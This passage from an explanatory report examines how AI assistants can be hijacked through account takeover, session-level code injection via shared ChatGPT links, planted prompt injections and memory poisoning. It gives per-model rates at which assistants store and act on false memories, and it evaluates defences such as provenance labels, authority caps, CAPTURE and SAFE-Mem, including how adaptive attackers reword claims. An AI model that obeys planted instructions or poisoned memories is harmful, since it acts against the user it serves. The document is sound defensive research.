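An executor, the person who settles a dead person's affairs, is the hardest case in the table. Executors log in from their own computers, search for bank statements, save copies of everything and may change the contact details. The Google hijackers did much the same, and the owner can't confirm that the executor has permission. A carer's permission may be easier to establish while the owner is alive, but the login data would look the same with or without it.

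### When the wrong person has the right device

Login scores make the opposite error when an abusive partner uses the owner's account: they mistake the partner for the owner. Suppose Maria's home address accounts for 80 percent of her logins and one in a million logins across all users, and an average share of the logins from it are attacks. By the formula, a login from there is 800,000 times more likely to come from Maria than from an attacker. But the calculation assumes that attackers pick accounts at random, so it doesn't apply to a man who lives with her and uses her laptop while she is asleep. If he does this often, his logins also become part of the history that defines what is normal for Maria.

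He may also pass the extra checks. He probably knows where she was born and the name of her first school, and he can pick up her phone and read out the code. When someone else has this much access, passing the checks does little to prove that she is the one using the account.

The main studies provide little evidence about account takeover by someone the victim knows, such as a partner. Bursztein and colleagues excluded attackers who knew the victim or had physical access to a device. The most capable attackers in Wiefling and colleagues' study might have had access to the victim's device or network, but the results do not separate partners from other attackers.

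The clearest cases come from murder trials. Zeng and Nini describe how Christopher Birks killed his wife Amanda and then sent texts from her phone to himself and her friends. Jamie Starbuck killed his wife Debbie and emailed her family and friends for almost three years, posing as her. He had noticed her fondness for semicolons and copied it, but forensic linguists could tell that he used them in a different grammatical role. Specialists had to compare a large amount of text to identify him by his style, and some recipients had believed the messages.

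A woman who leaves an abusive partner can show nearly every sign in the table. She buys a new phone, logs in from a new address, changes her recovery details, saves copies of her records and sends money to a new account. Her partner still has the old laptop on the home network. If the service trusts the familiar device more than the new one, it may lock her out and leave her partner logged in.

### Attacks that need no login

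Goyal (2026), in *Do the Math*, reports a flaw in ChatGPT that let an attacker bypass the login. Parameter's research team found in October 2026 that an attacker could prepare a conversation, publish it with ChatGPT's sharing feature and send somebody the link. If a signed-in user opened it, the attacker's code could run inside their session. The team showed that the code could list the victim's conversations, read a private one and send its contents elsewhere. It could also act as the victim. According to Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, OpenAI fixed the flaw on 26 October, two days before Parameter published its findings, and paid a $5,000 reward.

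A login score would not have detected this attack, because there was no new login. The victim had signed in earlier from the right device, network and browser, and a low score for that login would have been correct. The language model might have received no sign of the attack either, since the code could call the account's functions directly, without sending the assistant a message. Any message it did send would presumably have arrived on the user's own channel. The remaining evidence was the activity during the session. Few owners open one private conversation after another within seconds, so a system that monitored activity after login might have caught an attacker who copied the whole history.

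A thief can also skip the login by stealing a session token, the piece of data that keeps a user signed in. A security specialist told Hurley that thieves with valid tokens can impersonate users and insert instructions into their work with AI tools. If the thief uses the token on another computer, the service can detect the new address or browser by scoring the session again before a payment or an export. This check would not have detected the October attack, because the code ran in the victim's browser.

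## Instructions planted in documents, web pages and memory

An attacker who plants an instruction doesn't need Maria's password or a stolen session. Maria is using her own phone and would pass a fingerprint check, but someone else wrote one of the sentences her assistant is reading. A login score can't detect this, and neither can comparing her messages with her usual style, because she did write them.

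Language models are prone to this confusion because Maria's request, the email she asks about and the stored notes about her all reach the model as text. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that these models do not inherently distinguish instructions from data. Developers can train a model to prioritise instructions, or mark the data for it, but these methods only add the distinction afterwards. The NCSC suggests treating such a model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a system that outsiders can manipulate into acting for their benefit.

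The way Maria phrases a request also affects how often planted instructions succeed. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts users' tasks into three groups. In the first, the user names the action and all its details. In the second, the user names the action but leaves details, such as an amount, to a document. In the third, the user asks the agent to do whatever the content calls for. Planted instructions succeeded much more often in the third group. If Maria goes on holiday and asks her assistant to work through her inbox, the assistant has no specific request of hers to compare with an email about a 4,000-euro payment.

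*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) gathers 15,300 planted instructions from live websites, including a hidden one that appeared on 11 domains. Site owners may also plant instructions to keep AI tools away, so the figure isn't a count of attacks on users.

### A planted claim that returns as a preference

In memory poisoning, the source of a planted claim may have disappeared long before the claim has any effect. Suppose that in August Maria asks for a summary of an article about saving, and hidden text in the article asks the assistant to remember that she trusts a certain investment firm. The summary looks normal, but in October, when she asks where to keep the money she had put aside for her course, the assistant finds the note and recommends the firm. Her profile now describes a careful saver who has taken up investing, just as it would after a genuine change of mind. If she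 then insists on a savings account, her real preference will look like a sudden change of goals.

Companies are already trying to plant instructions in assistants' memory. In February 2026 Microsoft reported on web pages with a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 different requests of this kind. They came from 31 companies in 14 industries, all real businesses, including one that sold security products. One request was to remember a financial blog as "the go-to source for Crypto and Finance related topics". Another promoted a health service as a source of expertise, and the most aggressive put whole advertisements into memory.

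Microsoft counted attempts but not how many succeeded. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and several previously reported behaviours no longer occurred. In Microsoft's hypothetical example of the possible harm, a finance chief clicks such a button on a blog post and, weeks later, commits millions to the cloud provider that the assistant recommends.

A planted recommendation can also backfire. *The Injection Paradox* (2026) describes a test in which seven models recommended wireless earbuds after reading 40 documents, one of which contained an injection. GPT models recommended the promoted brand 23 percentage points more often, while Claude Sonnet recommended it 18 points less often and Claude Opus 46 points less often. An assistant that notices an injection can therefore still let it influence the answer, and a company might exploit this by planting clumsy praise for a rival.

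### How often assistants store and use false memories

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured each stage of an attack they call sleeper memory poisoning, in which a document plants a false memory that usually has no effect until a later conversation touches on its subject. The attacker controls the document but can't see the user's memory or take part in later chats. For the attack to work, the assistant must store the false claim, retrieve it in a later conversation and act on it.

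The researchers tested six models on 700 pairs of a document and a false memory. The documents included news articles, legal filings and computer code. In 500 pairs, the false memory was about things like the user's preferences and beliefs. In the other 200, it was about actions, such as where to send exported files. To test the later stages fairly, the researchers gave every model the same kinds of false memory, whether or not that model would have stored them itself.

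| Model | Stored false preference or belief | Stored false instruction about actions | Used the preference in a related chat | Followed the instruction in a related task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 42% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 54% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 69% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 83% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78% | 82% |
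| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 85% | 80% |

The storage figures are for assistants in which the model writes its own memories. When a separate program wrote them, the storage rate for preferences fell to 75.0 percent with GPT-5.5 and 13.6 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The last two columns cover cases in which the system had already retrieved the false memory. Claude rarely stored a false instruction about actions, but followed one in 60 percent of related tasks once it was in memory. This suggests that a model that resists instructions in documents may be much less resistant to those in its own memory.

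The system retrieved the false memory in at least 90 percent of related conversations and at most 18 percent of unrelated ones. Over all three stages, the attack worked in 41 to 74 percent of related conversations about preferences, depending on the model, and in 3 to 66 percent of related tasks involving actions. It worked in no more than 5 percent of unrelated ones, so Maria could use her assistant for weeks without noticing anything wrong.

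Pulipaka and colleagues also took 25 attacks that had already succeeded in their tests and tried them on the ordinary web versions of three products. ChatGPT and Claude each stored 24 of the false memories, and Kimi stored 22. Because the attacks were selected for their earlier success, the results show that the products were vulnerable but not how often a typical attack would succeed. Newer models may also resist better. Commercial preferences were among the easiest false memories to plant, while invented personal attributes were harder.

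### Traces inside the model

In the same study, the researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect whether a document contained a planted memory instruction. The probes used the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads. The best probes had AUROC scores between 0.93 and 0.99. A score of 0.99 means that, given a random injected document and a random clean one, the probe rates the injected one as more suspicious 99 percent of the time. Training on 125 documents was enough to exceed an AUROC of 0.95.

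A service could use a probe to hold back a suspicious memory before storing it. But running one requires access to the model's internals, and a probe trained on one model did no better than chance on another until the researchers aligned the two models' activations. The test also compared injected documents with clean ones, so it doesn't show how a probe would treat an honest letter that reports a change in Maria's life and asks her to update her records.

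### Labelling each statement by its source

Provenance offers a simpler first test: before asking whether a statement about Maria is plausible, the assistant asks which channel it came through. Only her own messages may change her preferences. In June 2026 Microsoft published five principles for safe memory that build on this idea, and an undated guide from Microsoft adds practical detail. Applied to the note about the investment firm, they would work as follows:

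1. Establish intent and provenance before storing anything. Each memory carries its source, the identity behind it, the time and the model version. Maria asked only for a summary, and the claim came from a web page, so the assistant does not store it as her preference.
2. Enforce boundaries outside the model. Fixed access rules in ordinary software, not instructions to the model, control who and what can reach her memory.
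3. Treat retrieval as a risk decision. If the note got through in August, the system checks it again in October for relevance, age and tampering before the model uses it.
4. Record the whole life of each memory. Investigators can trace the note to the article, see where it spread and restore the earlier version.
5. Keep users in control. Maria can see that the note shaped the recommendation, and she can edit or delete it.

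Microsoft 365 Copilot already filters out suspected injections before anything enters memory, compares explicit memory changes with what the user was trying to do, and logs each update. Microsoft describes a complete trail from source document to later behaviour as a goal. In its guide, it also warns of slower retrieval, more complex systems and a conflict between detailed logging and privacy.

The second principle matters because a label that the model can ignore gives uneven protection, as Pulipaka and colleagues' results show. One defence they tested marked outside text as untrusted and told the model not to form memories from it. With this defence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stored no false preferences, and GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 stored about 5 percent, but GPT-5.4 stored 69.6 percent and DeepSeek V4-Pro stored 78.8 percent.

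### Keeping the label when memory is summarised

When assistants shorten their notes to save space, they can easily lose the source of a claim. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, gave five small language models notes that an action was authorised, marked each note as unverified, and had the models compress the notes for memory. With no attacker involved, the compressed versions lost the warning in 36 to 90 percent of cases, depending on the model. A similar loss could turn "an email claims that Maria now uses this adviser" into "Maria uses this adviser".

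Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, propose a rule against this: a summary may preserve information but may not give it more authority than its source had. They rank sources from unknown, through external text, trusted tools and the user's history, to things the user has confirmed and the system itself. For each claim in a memory, the rule is

authority(claim) ≤ min{authority(source)}, taken over all the sources that support the claim

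The platform stores each memory's authority label in a separate field that the model writing the summary can't change. Before an action, ordinary software checks whether the relevant memories have enough authority for the level of risk. External text is enough for looking something up, but a payment requires information the user has confirmed. In tests without a defence, memories summarised by Qwen2.5-14B led to unauthorised actions in 93.3 percent of artificial attack cases. With the rule in place, no unauthorised high-risk actions were carried out, and confirmed actions still worked. That result depends on the labels and confirmations being correct, as the tests assumed.

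The rule is harder to apply to a profile that the assistant continually rewrites as one summary. If the system can't tell which source a detail came from, it must trust the detail only as much as the least trusted possible source. Facts that Maria stated herself could then lose their authority because the assistant had merged them with content from an email.

### Showing users what the assistant stored

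Microsoft advises people to delete memories they don't remember creating. That is difficult with real memory lists. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories from the ChatGPT histories that 80 users had donated. Users had explicitly asked for only 84 of them (4 percent), and ChatGPT had saved the rest unprompted. Yet 84 percent of all the memories were directly based on what the user had said. Maria would therefore find many true entries that she never asked for, and a planted one would not stand out.

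A list of memories helps little here unless it shows where each one came from. If an entry read "prefers this investment firm; from an article you asked me to summarise on 12 August", Maria could spot the error at once. Showing sources would also help her catch honest mistakes, such as a remark about her sister that the assistant recorded as a fact about Maria.

### Where labels fail

Someone else's words can enter Maria's own channel through pasting or through the buttons that Microsoft found, which put a company's text into her input box. In Hossain and colleagues' test, pasted passages made up a third of the poisoning cases but about half of the attacks that got past their system. Finer labels could separate what Maria typed from what she pasted or what a link filled in. But people also paste their own notes, and Maria might retype a sentence from a letter she believes.

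An assistant can also know where a text came from but mistake whose preference it describes. *Is it my preference?* (Bu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied assistants that read posts by other people's assistants. The posts identified their publisher and described the preferences of the publisher's own user, but the reading assistants often stored these as preferences of the person they served. Across five memory systems and six models, an attack exploiting this error steered assistants to a tool of the attacker's choice in 92 percent of attempts on average, and led them to disclose private information in 70 percent. A memory therefore needs to record whom a statement is about as well as where it came from.

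The opposite error is to miss a genuine change because it reaches the assistant from outside the user's own messages. Maria might forward a letter saying that her college has closed the course, or a relative might add the funeral to a shared calendar. A rule that ignores everything except her own messages would miss both. Hossain and colleagues found that a filter based only on provenance failed to adopt about a quarter of genuine updates.

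Strict rules can also stop an assistant from doing its job. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents 60 tasks that each require the agent to follow at least one helpful outside instruction, such as a request to log in before paying. With no attack and no defence, GPT-4o completed 53 percent of them. It completed 10 percent or fewer with any of four defences that screened out outside instructions or fixed the agent's tools or plan in advance. The models were older, and the researchers had told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation. The drop might be much smaller for an assistant that could ask Maria about an unexpected step.

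The assistant can avoid some of these losses by treating a document as evidence of an event without inferring from it what Maria wants. From the college's letter, it could store "a forwarded letter reports that the course has closed" and ask about her plans the next time teaching comes up. Even a genuine letter would not justify storing "Maria no longer wants to teach".

### If the payee's details came from an email

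In the original story, Maria typed her three requests herself. Suppose the undertaker's bank details were in an email instead. Her request to the assistant would then determine what it may rely on.

| Maria's message | Source of the account number | What her message authorises |
|---|---|---|
| She types the amount, the name and the account number | Maria | The payment, including the account |
| "Pay the undertaker's bill in my inbox" | Email | Paying the undertaker, but not this particular account |
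| "Work through my inbox" | Email | No specific payment |

In the second case, Maria does want to pay and the request came through her own channel, but an attacker may have sent a copy of the bill with a different account number. A single label for the whole request would not reveal this. Xu and colleagues guard against it by tracing the source of each detail of an action, including the recipient. Under their rule, the assistant could prepare the payment but could not send it until Maria had confirmed that account. Her approval of some other payment would not count.

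Confirmation helps only if Maria has a way to know the right number. The assistant would label both the real bill and the forged one "email". Xu and colleagues do not cover attacks that trick the user into giving a real confirmation. If Maria copied the number from the forged bill by hand, the assistant would label it as coming from her, and its provenance record would not show the email.

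## Judging a contradictory statement by the user's history

When an attacker's words reach the assistant inside Maria's own message, the channel label doesn't help, so the assistant has to rely on her history. "I don't want to teach any more" is easier to believe if she has complained about her school placement since the spring than if she paid the course deposit yesterday. Hossain and colleagues published CAPTURE in September 2026 to make this kind of judgement. It compares a statement that contradicts the assistant's memory with the user's history, then decides how to handle the statement. They also prove a limit on how well any rule can perform using only when and how a statement arrived.

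### A limit on simple rules

Existing systems use two easily recorded features, the channel label and recency (the time since anything last confirmed the belief that the new statement contradicts). An attacker can imitate both by choosing when to plant a claim and placing it where the user is likely to copy it.

A rule that sees only these two features can make two errors. Let FUR be the share of planted claims it accepts, and RRL the share of genuine changes it rejects. Against the attacker's best imitation,

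FUR + RRL ≥ 1 − δ

where δ measures how far that imitation remains distinguishable from genuine changes. It is the largest gap that any such rule can open between the share of genuine changes it accepts and the share of planted claims it accepts. The two errors always add up to one minus this gap, so their sum cannot fall below 1 − δ. If the imitation is perfect, δ is 0, and a rule that accepts 90 percent of genuine changes also accepts 90 percent of planted claims.

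In this invented example, δ is 0.3:

| Channel | Old belief last confirmed | Share of genuine changes | Share of planted claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | Within a month | 30% | 20% |
| User's message | Longer ago | 60% | 40% |
| Document | Within a month | 3% | 15% |
| Document | Longer ago | 7% | 25% |

δ is half the sum of the differences between the last two columns (10, 20, 12 and 18 points), which is 30 points. Statisticians call this the total variation distance. A rule that accepts everything in the user's messages accepts 90 percent of genuine changes and 60 percent of planted claims, and no rule using these features can accept as many genuine changes while accepting fewer planted claims. A rule that accepts only 10 percent of planted claims must reject at least 60 percent of genuine changes.

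To measure the distance, Hossain and colleagues paired 480 planted claims with 480 genuine changes, matched by topic, point in the conversation and kind of belief. The distance was 0.335, so the two error rates of any rule based on recency and channel had to add up to at least 0.665. A rule based on the channel alone accepted 20.8 percent of the planted claims and rejected 45.6 percent of the genuine changes. These rates add up to about 0.665, so no rule using the two features could have had a meaningfully lower total error on this sample. The measurement covers one particular attacker, and a better imitator would reduce the distance and raise the minimum total error.

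### When history changes the decision

Against a given attacker, the best rule that uses the whole history is never worse than the best rule based on recency and channel, because it can ignore whatever it doesn't need. It is better only if the history reverses some decisions. Suppose a statement that Maria has given up teaching arrives in her own messages, 40 days after she last mentioned the plan. In one possible history she has already missed two application deadlines, and in another she has just bought the textbooks. Using the history helps if the statement is more likely to be genuine than planted in the first case and more likely to be planted in the second. If the same explanation is more likely in both cases, the history changes the assistant's confidence but not its decision.

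Hossain and colleagues divided their paired claims into 32 combinations of recency and channel. In 12 of them, the history suggested that some claims were genuine and others planted. They also trained a separate classifier on the full histories, and its accuracy, averaged over genuine and planted claims, was 83.5 percent. Its error rates on the two kinds of claim therefore add up to 0.33, about half the lowest total possible with recency and channel alone.

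The proof that history helps assumes that the attacker does not react to the rule. An attacker who knows that the assistant reads a user's history can choose claims that fit it.

### When asking beats deciding

A question to the user can beat the limit because it gives the assistant new information. Let e be the chance that the assistant's best guess is wrong, ε the chance that the answer to its question is wrong, and κ the cost of asking, as a fraction of the cost of a wrong decision. Asking is then worthwhile when

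e > κ + ε

In the benchmark, the stored answers were wrong 8 percent of the time, and the penalty for delaying a reply by one turn was about 0.094. With those values, an assistant should ask whenever its chance of error exceeds 17.4 percent, so it should decide for itself if it is 90 percent sure and ask if it is 70 percent sure. The threshold is only illustrative, because Hossain and colleagues could not establish that the penalty they measured is on the scale the formula requires.

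The formula also gives equal weight to wrongly accepting a claim and wrongly rejecting one. It is partly circular, as the paper acknowledges, because the definition of a genuine change depends in part on what the user confirms when asked.

An assistant also has to recognise when it needs to ask the user a question. *Remember, Verify, or Ask?* (Li, Yao and Zheng, 2026) tested how four models chose between storing a piece of information, using it once, checking it against an outside source and asking the user about it. With written rules to follow, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose to check in all 18 cases that called for it, but chose to ask in only 8 of the 12 that called for a question. Models did worse at asking than at checking in all 12 combinations of model and prompt. The difference was statistically significant in only three, none of them involving a Claude model, so this is weak evidence of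 a general tendency.

### The six actions

CAPTURE first passes each message, document or tool result to a small language model, which extracts any claim about the user. The model also records the claim's direction, its scope, whether it sounds permanent, which channel it came through, and the model's confidence in the extraction. About seven in ten items contain no preference, so training rewards the model for extracting nothing from them.

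A second component, the gate, keeps a running numerical summary h of the user's state. Between messages, h changes according to dh/dt = f(h), where f is a neural network, so nine days of silence change it more than nine minutes do. The gate then assigns a probability to each of six actions. The last column of the table shows how often the gate chose each action when that action was the correct one. The examples are invented.

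| Action | Example | Chosen when correct |
|---|---|---|
| Retain the old belief | After a bad day, Maria jokes that she'd rather clean drains than teach | 82% |
| Add a new belief | She mentions that she is learning Portuguese | 76% |
| Narrow a belief to one setting | She likes detail, but wants short answers while travelling | 72% |
| Revise the belief | She says she has decided not to teach | 73% |
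| Quarantine the claim | A shared file says she has changed career | 78% |
| Ask the user | "Drop the teaching thing" could mean one course or the whole plan | 68% |

CAPTURE asks when the probabilities are spread too widely across the actions. Hossain and colleagues measure the spread by entropy, −Σ p log p, and set the threshold at 1.24, which is about the entropy of an even split between three or four actions. They chose the threshold so that CAPTURE would ask at most once in twelve turns. In the test, it asked on 7.8 percent of turns. It asked in 70 percent of the cases that needed a question, and 79 percent of its questions were needed.

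### Three layers of memory and a quarantine

CAPTURE stores its beliefs in three layers that fade at different speeds. A belief's confidence d days after something last confirmed it is

c₀ × σ × e^(−γd)

where c₀ is the confidence at the time of writing, σ is an adjustment between 0 and 1 from the gate, and γ is the layer's decay rate. Leaving the adjustment aside, the rates work out as follows:

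| Layer | Example | Decay rate per day | Half-life | Left after 9 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Maria plans to teach | 0.01 | 69 days | 91% |
| Contextual | She wants short answers about work | 0.1 | 7 days | 41% |
| Transient | She is looking for a hotel tonight | 0.5 | 1.4 days | 1% |

Hossain and colleagues chose these rates because they worked best on their synthetic data, so the rates don't measure how fast people change. If Maria didn't mention a career plan for six months, CAPTURE's confidence in it would fall to about a sixth of its original level, even if she still held the plan just as firmly. When the researchers let CAPTURE learn the rates, all three moved towards 0.08, and it followed 3.1 percentage points fewer genuine changes.

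Overwriting a stable belief takes two confident statements from the user in separate sessions, or three in one session. Maria's 3 a.m. message alone would therefore not erase her teaching plan, but an abrupt change can be accepted if she repeats it, unlike in Lane and Brodley's program. An attacker can use repetition too. Among the attacks that succeeded against CAPTURE, 21 percent repeatedly asserted a small shift over many turns, which looks much like gradual drift.

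A claim in quarantine stays in memory, but the assistant can't retrieve it or let it affect a reply. Its weight decays at 0.135 a day and reaches the cut-off of 0.15 after 14 days. If a later statement supports the claim within those 14 days, CAPTURE moves the claim into one of the three layers. The supporting statement must closely match the claim's meaning and scope, the gate must classify it as authentic, and it can't be in quarantine itself. Without support, the claim moves to a log the assistant doesn't consult, and only an explicit correction from the user can bring it back.

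Of the attacks that CAPTURE blocked, 58 percent failed because the planted claim expired in quarantine. Quarantine works because most planted claims appear once and nothing later supports them. But if the claim that Maria has given up teaching is quarantined and she doesn't open the assistant for three weeks after the funeral, that claim expires too, even though her change is genuine.

Before replying, CAPTURE generates eight candidate answers and picks one based on usefulness and safety. Nothing in memory can loosen the safety limit. CAPTURE also regenerates the reply without each of the main memories it cited, to find out which ones actually affected the answer. This check could help the owner of a poisoned profile trace a strange recommendation. The whole system adds about 2.5 seconds to each turn, and the memory check takes roughly one second of that.

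### Results against simpler rules

The benchmark contains 2,400 short histories of 12 to 20 events each, five for each of 480 simulated users: one with no change, one with a genuine change, one with harmless noise such as sarcasm and typing errors, one with an attack, and one with a conflict between the user's wishes and safety. Hossain and colleagues kept 96 users for the final test and had a different language model write their histories, so that CAPTURE could not succeed just by recognising the style of its training data.

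An attack counted as successful only if the assistant's reply followed the planted preference.

| Method | Attacks that succeeded | Genuine updates followed | Noise stored as a preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the latest statement | 51.6% | 85.7% | 41.2% |
| Replace old beliefs but keep their history (StateMem) | 34.8% | 81.5% | 24.1% |
| Trust only the user's channel | 20.0% | 74.1% | 19.6% |
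| Transformer with the same training labels | 15.9% | 82.1% | 12.4% |
| CAPTURE | 11.5% | 83.5% | 8.9% |

CAPTURE beat the channel rule on all three measures and followed only slightly fewer genuine updates than the rule that trusts the latest statement. The attack figures are higher if every planted claim the assistant could retrieve counts as a success, whether or not it affected a reply. By that measure, 18.8 percent of attacks succeeded against CAPTURE, 27.5 percent against the channel rule and 69.0 percent against trusting the latest statement.

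After an abrupt change, CAPTURE's replies were no better than those of the rule that trusts the latest statement. On a scale from 0 to 1, both fell short of the best available reply by 0.26 on average, while the channel rule fell short by 0.31. CAPTURE did better when an old preference returned or when two preferences applied in different settings. So for a sudden change like Maria's, using the history made the assistant safer but no better at adapting than if it had trusted the latest statement.

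Most of the improvement came from training on labelled histories rather than from CAPTURE's design. The Transformer in the table, a standard neural network for sequences, had the same labels, histories and opportunities to ask questions as CAPTURE, but no memory layers or continuous-time summary. It achieved about four-fifths of CAPTURE's reduction in successful attacks relative to StateMem. CAPTURE's further reduction of 4.4 points is statistically significant (p = 0.003).

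Removing single parts of CAPTURE gave similar results. Removing the gate raised the attack success rate by 22 percentage points. Removing the channel labels raised it by 14 points, so history works best when combined with provenance. Removing the memory layers lowered the acceptance rate for genuine updates by 5.4 points. The continuous-time equation mattered much less, as removing it raised the attack success rate by only 2.1 points.

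The final portion of the test contained 192 planted claims and 132 genuine updates, a higher share of attacks than in real life. If only 10 of every 10,000 contradictory statements were planted (an invented rate), CAPTURE would stop about four more attacks than trusting the latest statement would, but miss about 220 more genuine changes. Whether that is better overall depends on how much harm a successful attack does compared with a missed change. CAPTURE also stored far less noise, which would help even users who are never attacked.

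### Pasted text and attackers who adapt

The overall attack rates hide a large difference between kinds of attack:

| Method | Instruction in a document or tool result | Poisoned summary | Text the user pasted in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the latest statement | 56.8% | 48.7% | 49.2% |
| Trust only the user's channel | 4.8% | 11.6% | 43.6% |
| CAPTURE | 7.0% | 10.0% | 17.5% |

For claims that arrive openly in a document, the channel rule is simpler and slightly safer. CAPTURE's advantage comes almost entirely from pasted text, where the label is misleading and only the user's history gives any reason for doubt.

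Hossain and colleagues then tested CAPTURE against an attacker who has a copy of its trained model. The attacker writes 32 versions of a claim, runs them through the copy and plants the one the copy is most likely to accept. The share of successful attacks more than doubled, to 24.7 percent overall and 38.1 percent for pasted text. The channel rule let through 22.1 percent of the same attacks. That difference is within the range of chance, so CAPTURE no longer had a security advantage against this attacker. It still followed more genuine updates than the channel rule did (83.5 against 74.1 percent).

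Rewording helps the attacker so much because CAPTURE's judgement depends on the text of the claim. The channel rule doesn't use the wording, so an attacker gains little by changing it. The attacker needed the trained model, so a company could make the attack harder by keeping its model private, but that protection would disappear if the model leaked or if a similar model worked just as well for the attacker.

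A milder test used 240 attacks by 12 outsiders who knew nothing about how CAPTURE works. The attacks succeeded 18.3 percent of the time against CAPTURE, 26.3 percent against the channel rule and 50.4 percent against trusting the latest statement. The methods ranked in the same order as before, but the benchmark's own attacks had made CAPTURE look stronger than it was.

### Forty people's histories

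To test with real users instead of simulated ones, Hossain and colleagues had 40 people use an assistant without memory for four to six sessions over two to three weeks. CAPTURE's extractor found preferences, and the participants labelled each one as genuine, temporary, specific to one setting or wrong. The researchers then replayed the conversations to each system, inserting six attacks per person that the participants never saw.

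CAPTURE let 12 percent of these attacks succeed, compared with 15 percent for the channel rule, 17 percent for the Transformer and 43 percent for trusting the latest statement. The 5-point gap between CAPTURE and the Transformer could be due to chance (p = 0.064), and the gap between CAPTURE and the channel rule is smaller. An AI judge preferred CAPTURE's replies to those of an assistant without memory 67.5 percent of the time, compared with 58.5 percent for the channel rule and 60.5 percent for trusting the latest statement.

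The replay is better evidence than the simulated histories are that CAPTURE can cope with how people really talk, but it contains few large preference changes, which matter most here. The HorizonBench survey suggests that each person has roughly two a year, so 40 people would have about four in total in two and a half weeks. The researchers also wrote the attacks themselves. Whenever CAPTURE asked a question, the participant's stored label supplied the answer, so the answers always agreed with the labels used for scoring.

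The models were also small. Those writing the replies had about 8 billion parameters and the gate's had 3 billion, so the results don't show how a leading commercial model would handle the same histories. Tests on ordinary use are especially important because behavioural signs of memory poisoning can distinguish attacks well in an evaluation but then almost always raise false alarms on harmless use that follows the same course, according to a finding by Leong cited in *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (2026). *MemoryDojo* (2026), a newer benchmark that follows planted claims over many sessions, could provide a more independent test, but it leaves the systematic comparison of defences to later work.

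### Evidence from other memory systems

*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) also supports the claim that channel labels alone force a bad compromise. Karunanidhi added plainly worded false statements, such as a wrong count of the user's playlists, to an assistant's memory. These statements made up 1.2 percent of the memory and cut the assistant's accuracy from 85 to 30 percent. A filter for malicious content rejected none of the 360 statements, because nothing in the text of a wrong number shows that it is wrong.

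Karunanidhi then ranked memories partly by how much the assistant should trust the channel they came from. A small weight on trust made no measurable difference. With a large weight, accuracy recovered to 70 percent in a test where most untrusted material was harmless but not needed for the answers. When the answers came from untrusted channels, the same weight excluded all the relevant memories, and accuracy fell to 4 percent.

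Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, studied a memory that stores a probability for each possible value of a fact and updates it by Bayes' theorem. On ordinary conversations, this was no better than keeping the latest value. In a test with contradictory statements it scored 100 against 67, but only once the system had an estimate of how reliable each statement was. Estimates based on wording were easy to exploit, and a confidently phrased false claim was rated 0.96 out of 1. Singh therefore capped each statement's reliability at that of its source. Flooding the memory with planted claims then never worked, but the method needs a way to trace claims through summaries and tools, and Singh did not build one.

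### Limiting what a claim can do

*SAFE-Mem* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) instead limits how much a claim can affect the assistant's behaviour according to its source, which avoids guessing whether the claim is genuine. It ranks claims in five levels, from weakest to strongest: a description of what a source said, a fact about somebody, a preference, a standing rule and a permission. A web page or email can supply only a description, while the user's own messages can supply any of the five. Each claim counts at its own level or the highest level its source may supply, whichever is lower.

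With SAFE-Mem, the assistant could use a forwarded letter about Maria's course to answer "what did the college write?" but not "what does Maria want to do next?". SAFE-Mem often stores planted claims but hardly ever retrieves them for a question they could corrupt. On a benchmark of memory attacks, it cut the attack success rate from 26.7 to 2.6 percent with GPT-5.6-terra and from 49.8 to 6.2 percent with GPT-4o-mini. Rewording the attacks to target SAFE-Mem's weak points raised these reduced rates by at most 1.4 percentage points, because a document's wording cannot change the level of its channel. These figures can't be compared with CAPTURE's because the benchmarks and models differ.

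SAFE-Mem also retained more of what users explicitly asked it to keep. With GPT-5.6-terra, it answered 86.3 percent of questions about this information, compared with 75.9 percent without a defence. A stricter system, TMA-NM, let through about as few attacks but answered only 9.6 percent of those questions, because it withheld everything derived from outside content. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026), which introduced TMA-NM, justifies this strictness by arguing that attackers can disguise a claim's origin, for instance by having the assistant summarise it.

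But SAFE-Mem does little to recognise a change of mind. If Maria said in January that she wanted to teach and says in October that she doesn't, both statements come from her and have the same authority. SAFE-Mem marks both as contested and has the assistant report the disagreement. Pasted text would presumably count as her own words too. An assistant could use limits like SAFE-Mem's for claims from outside and a history like CAPTURE's for contradictions within the user's own channel.

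*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) gives a reason to judge such contradictions when they arrive, while the context is still available. One defence in the study had a model look at each retrieved memory on its own and drop any that seemed planted. The test included no attacks, but the model withheld at least one memory from 14.9 percent of questions, and a blind check found 48 of 50 sampled removals unjustified. The removals had no detectable effect on accuracy. Another defence, a rule that blocked everything except the user's messages, never removed anything because all the messages came from users.

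### Who counts as the user

Hossain and colleagues leave out impersonation and assume that no attacker can falsify the answer to a question. A thief using Maria's account could say in two separate sessions that she has given up teaching, which is enough to overwrite a stable belief, and could confirm it if CAPTURE asked. The gate might still flag the statement because of her history, but the benchmark contains no thieves, so its results don't show whether it would.

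CAPTURE also determines what the assistant should believe about Maria, which is a different decision from whether to send 4,000 euros. It can quarantine a doubtful preference for two weeks with little harm, but an undertaker's bill may be due sooner.

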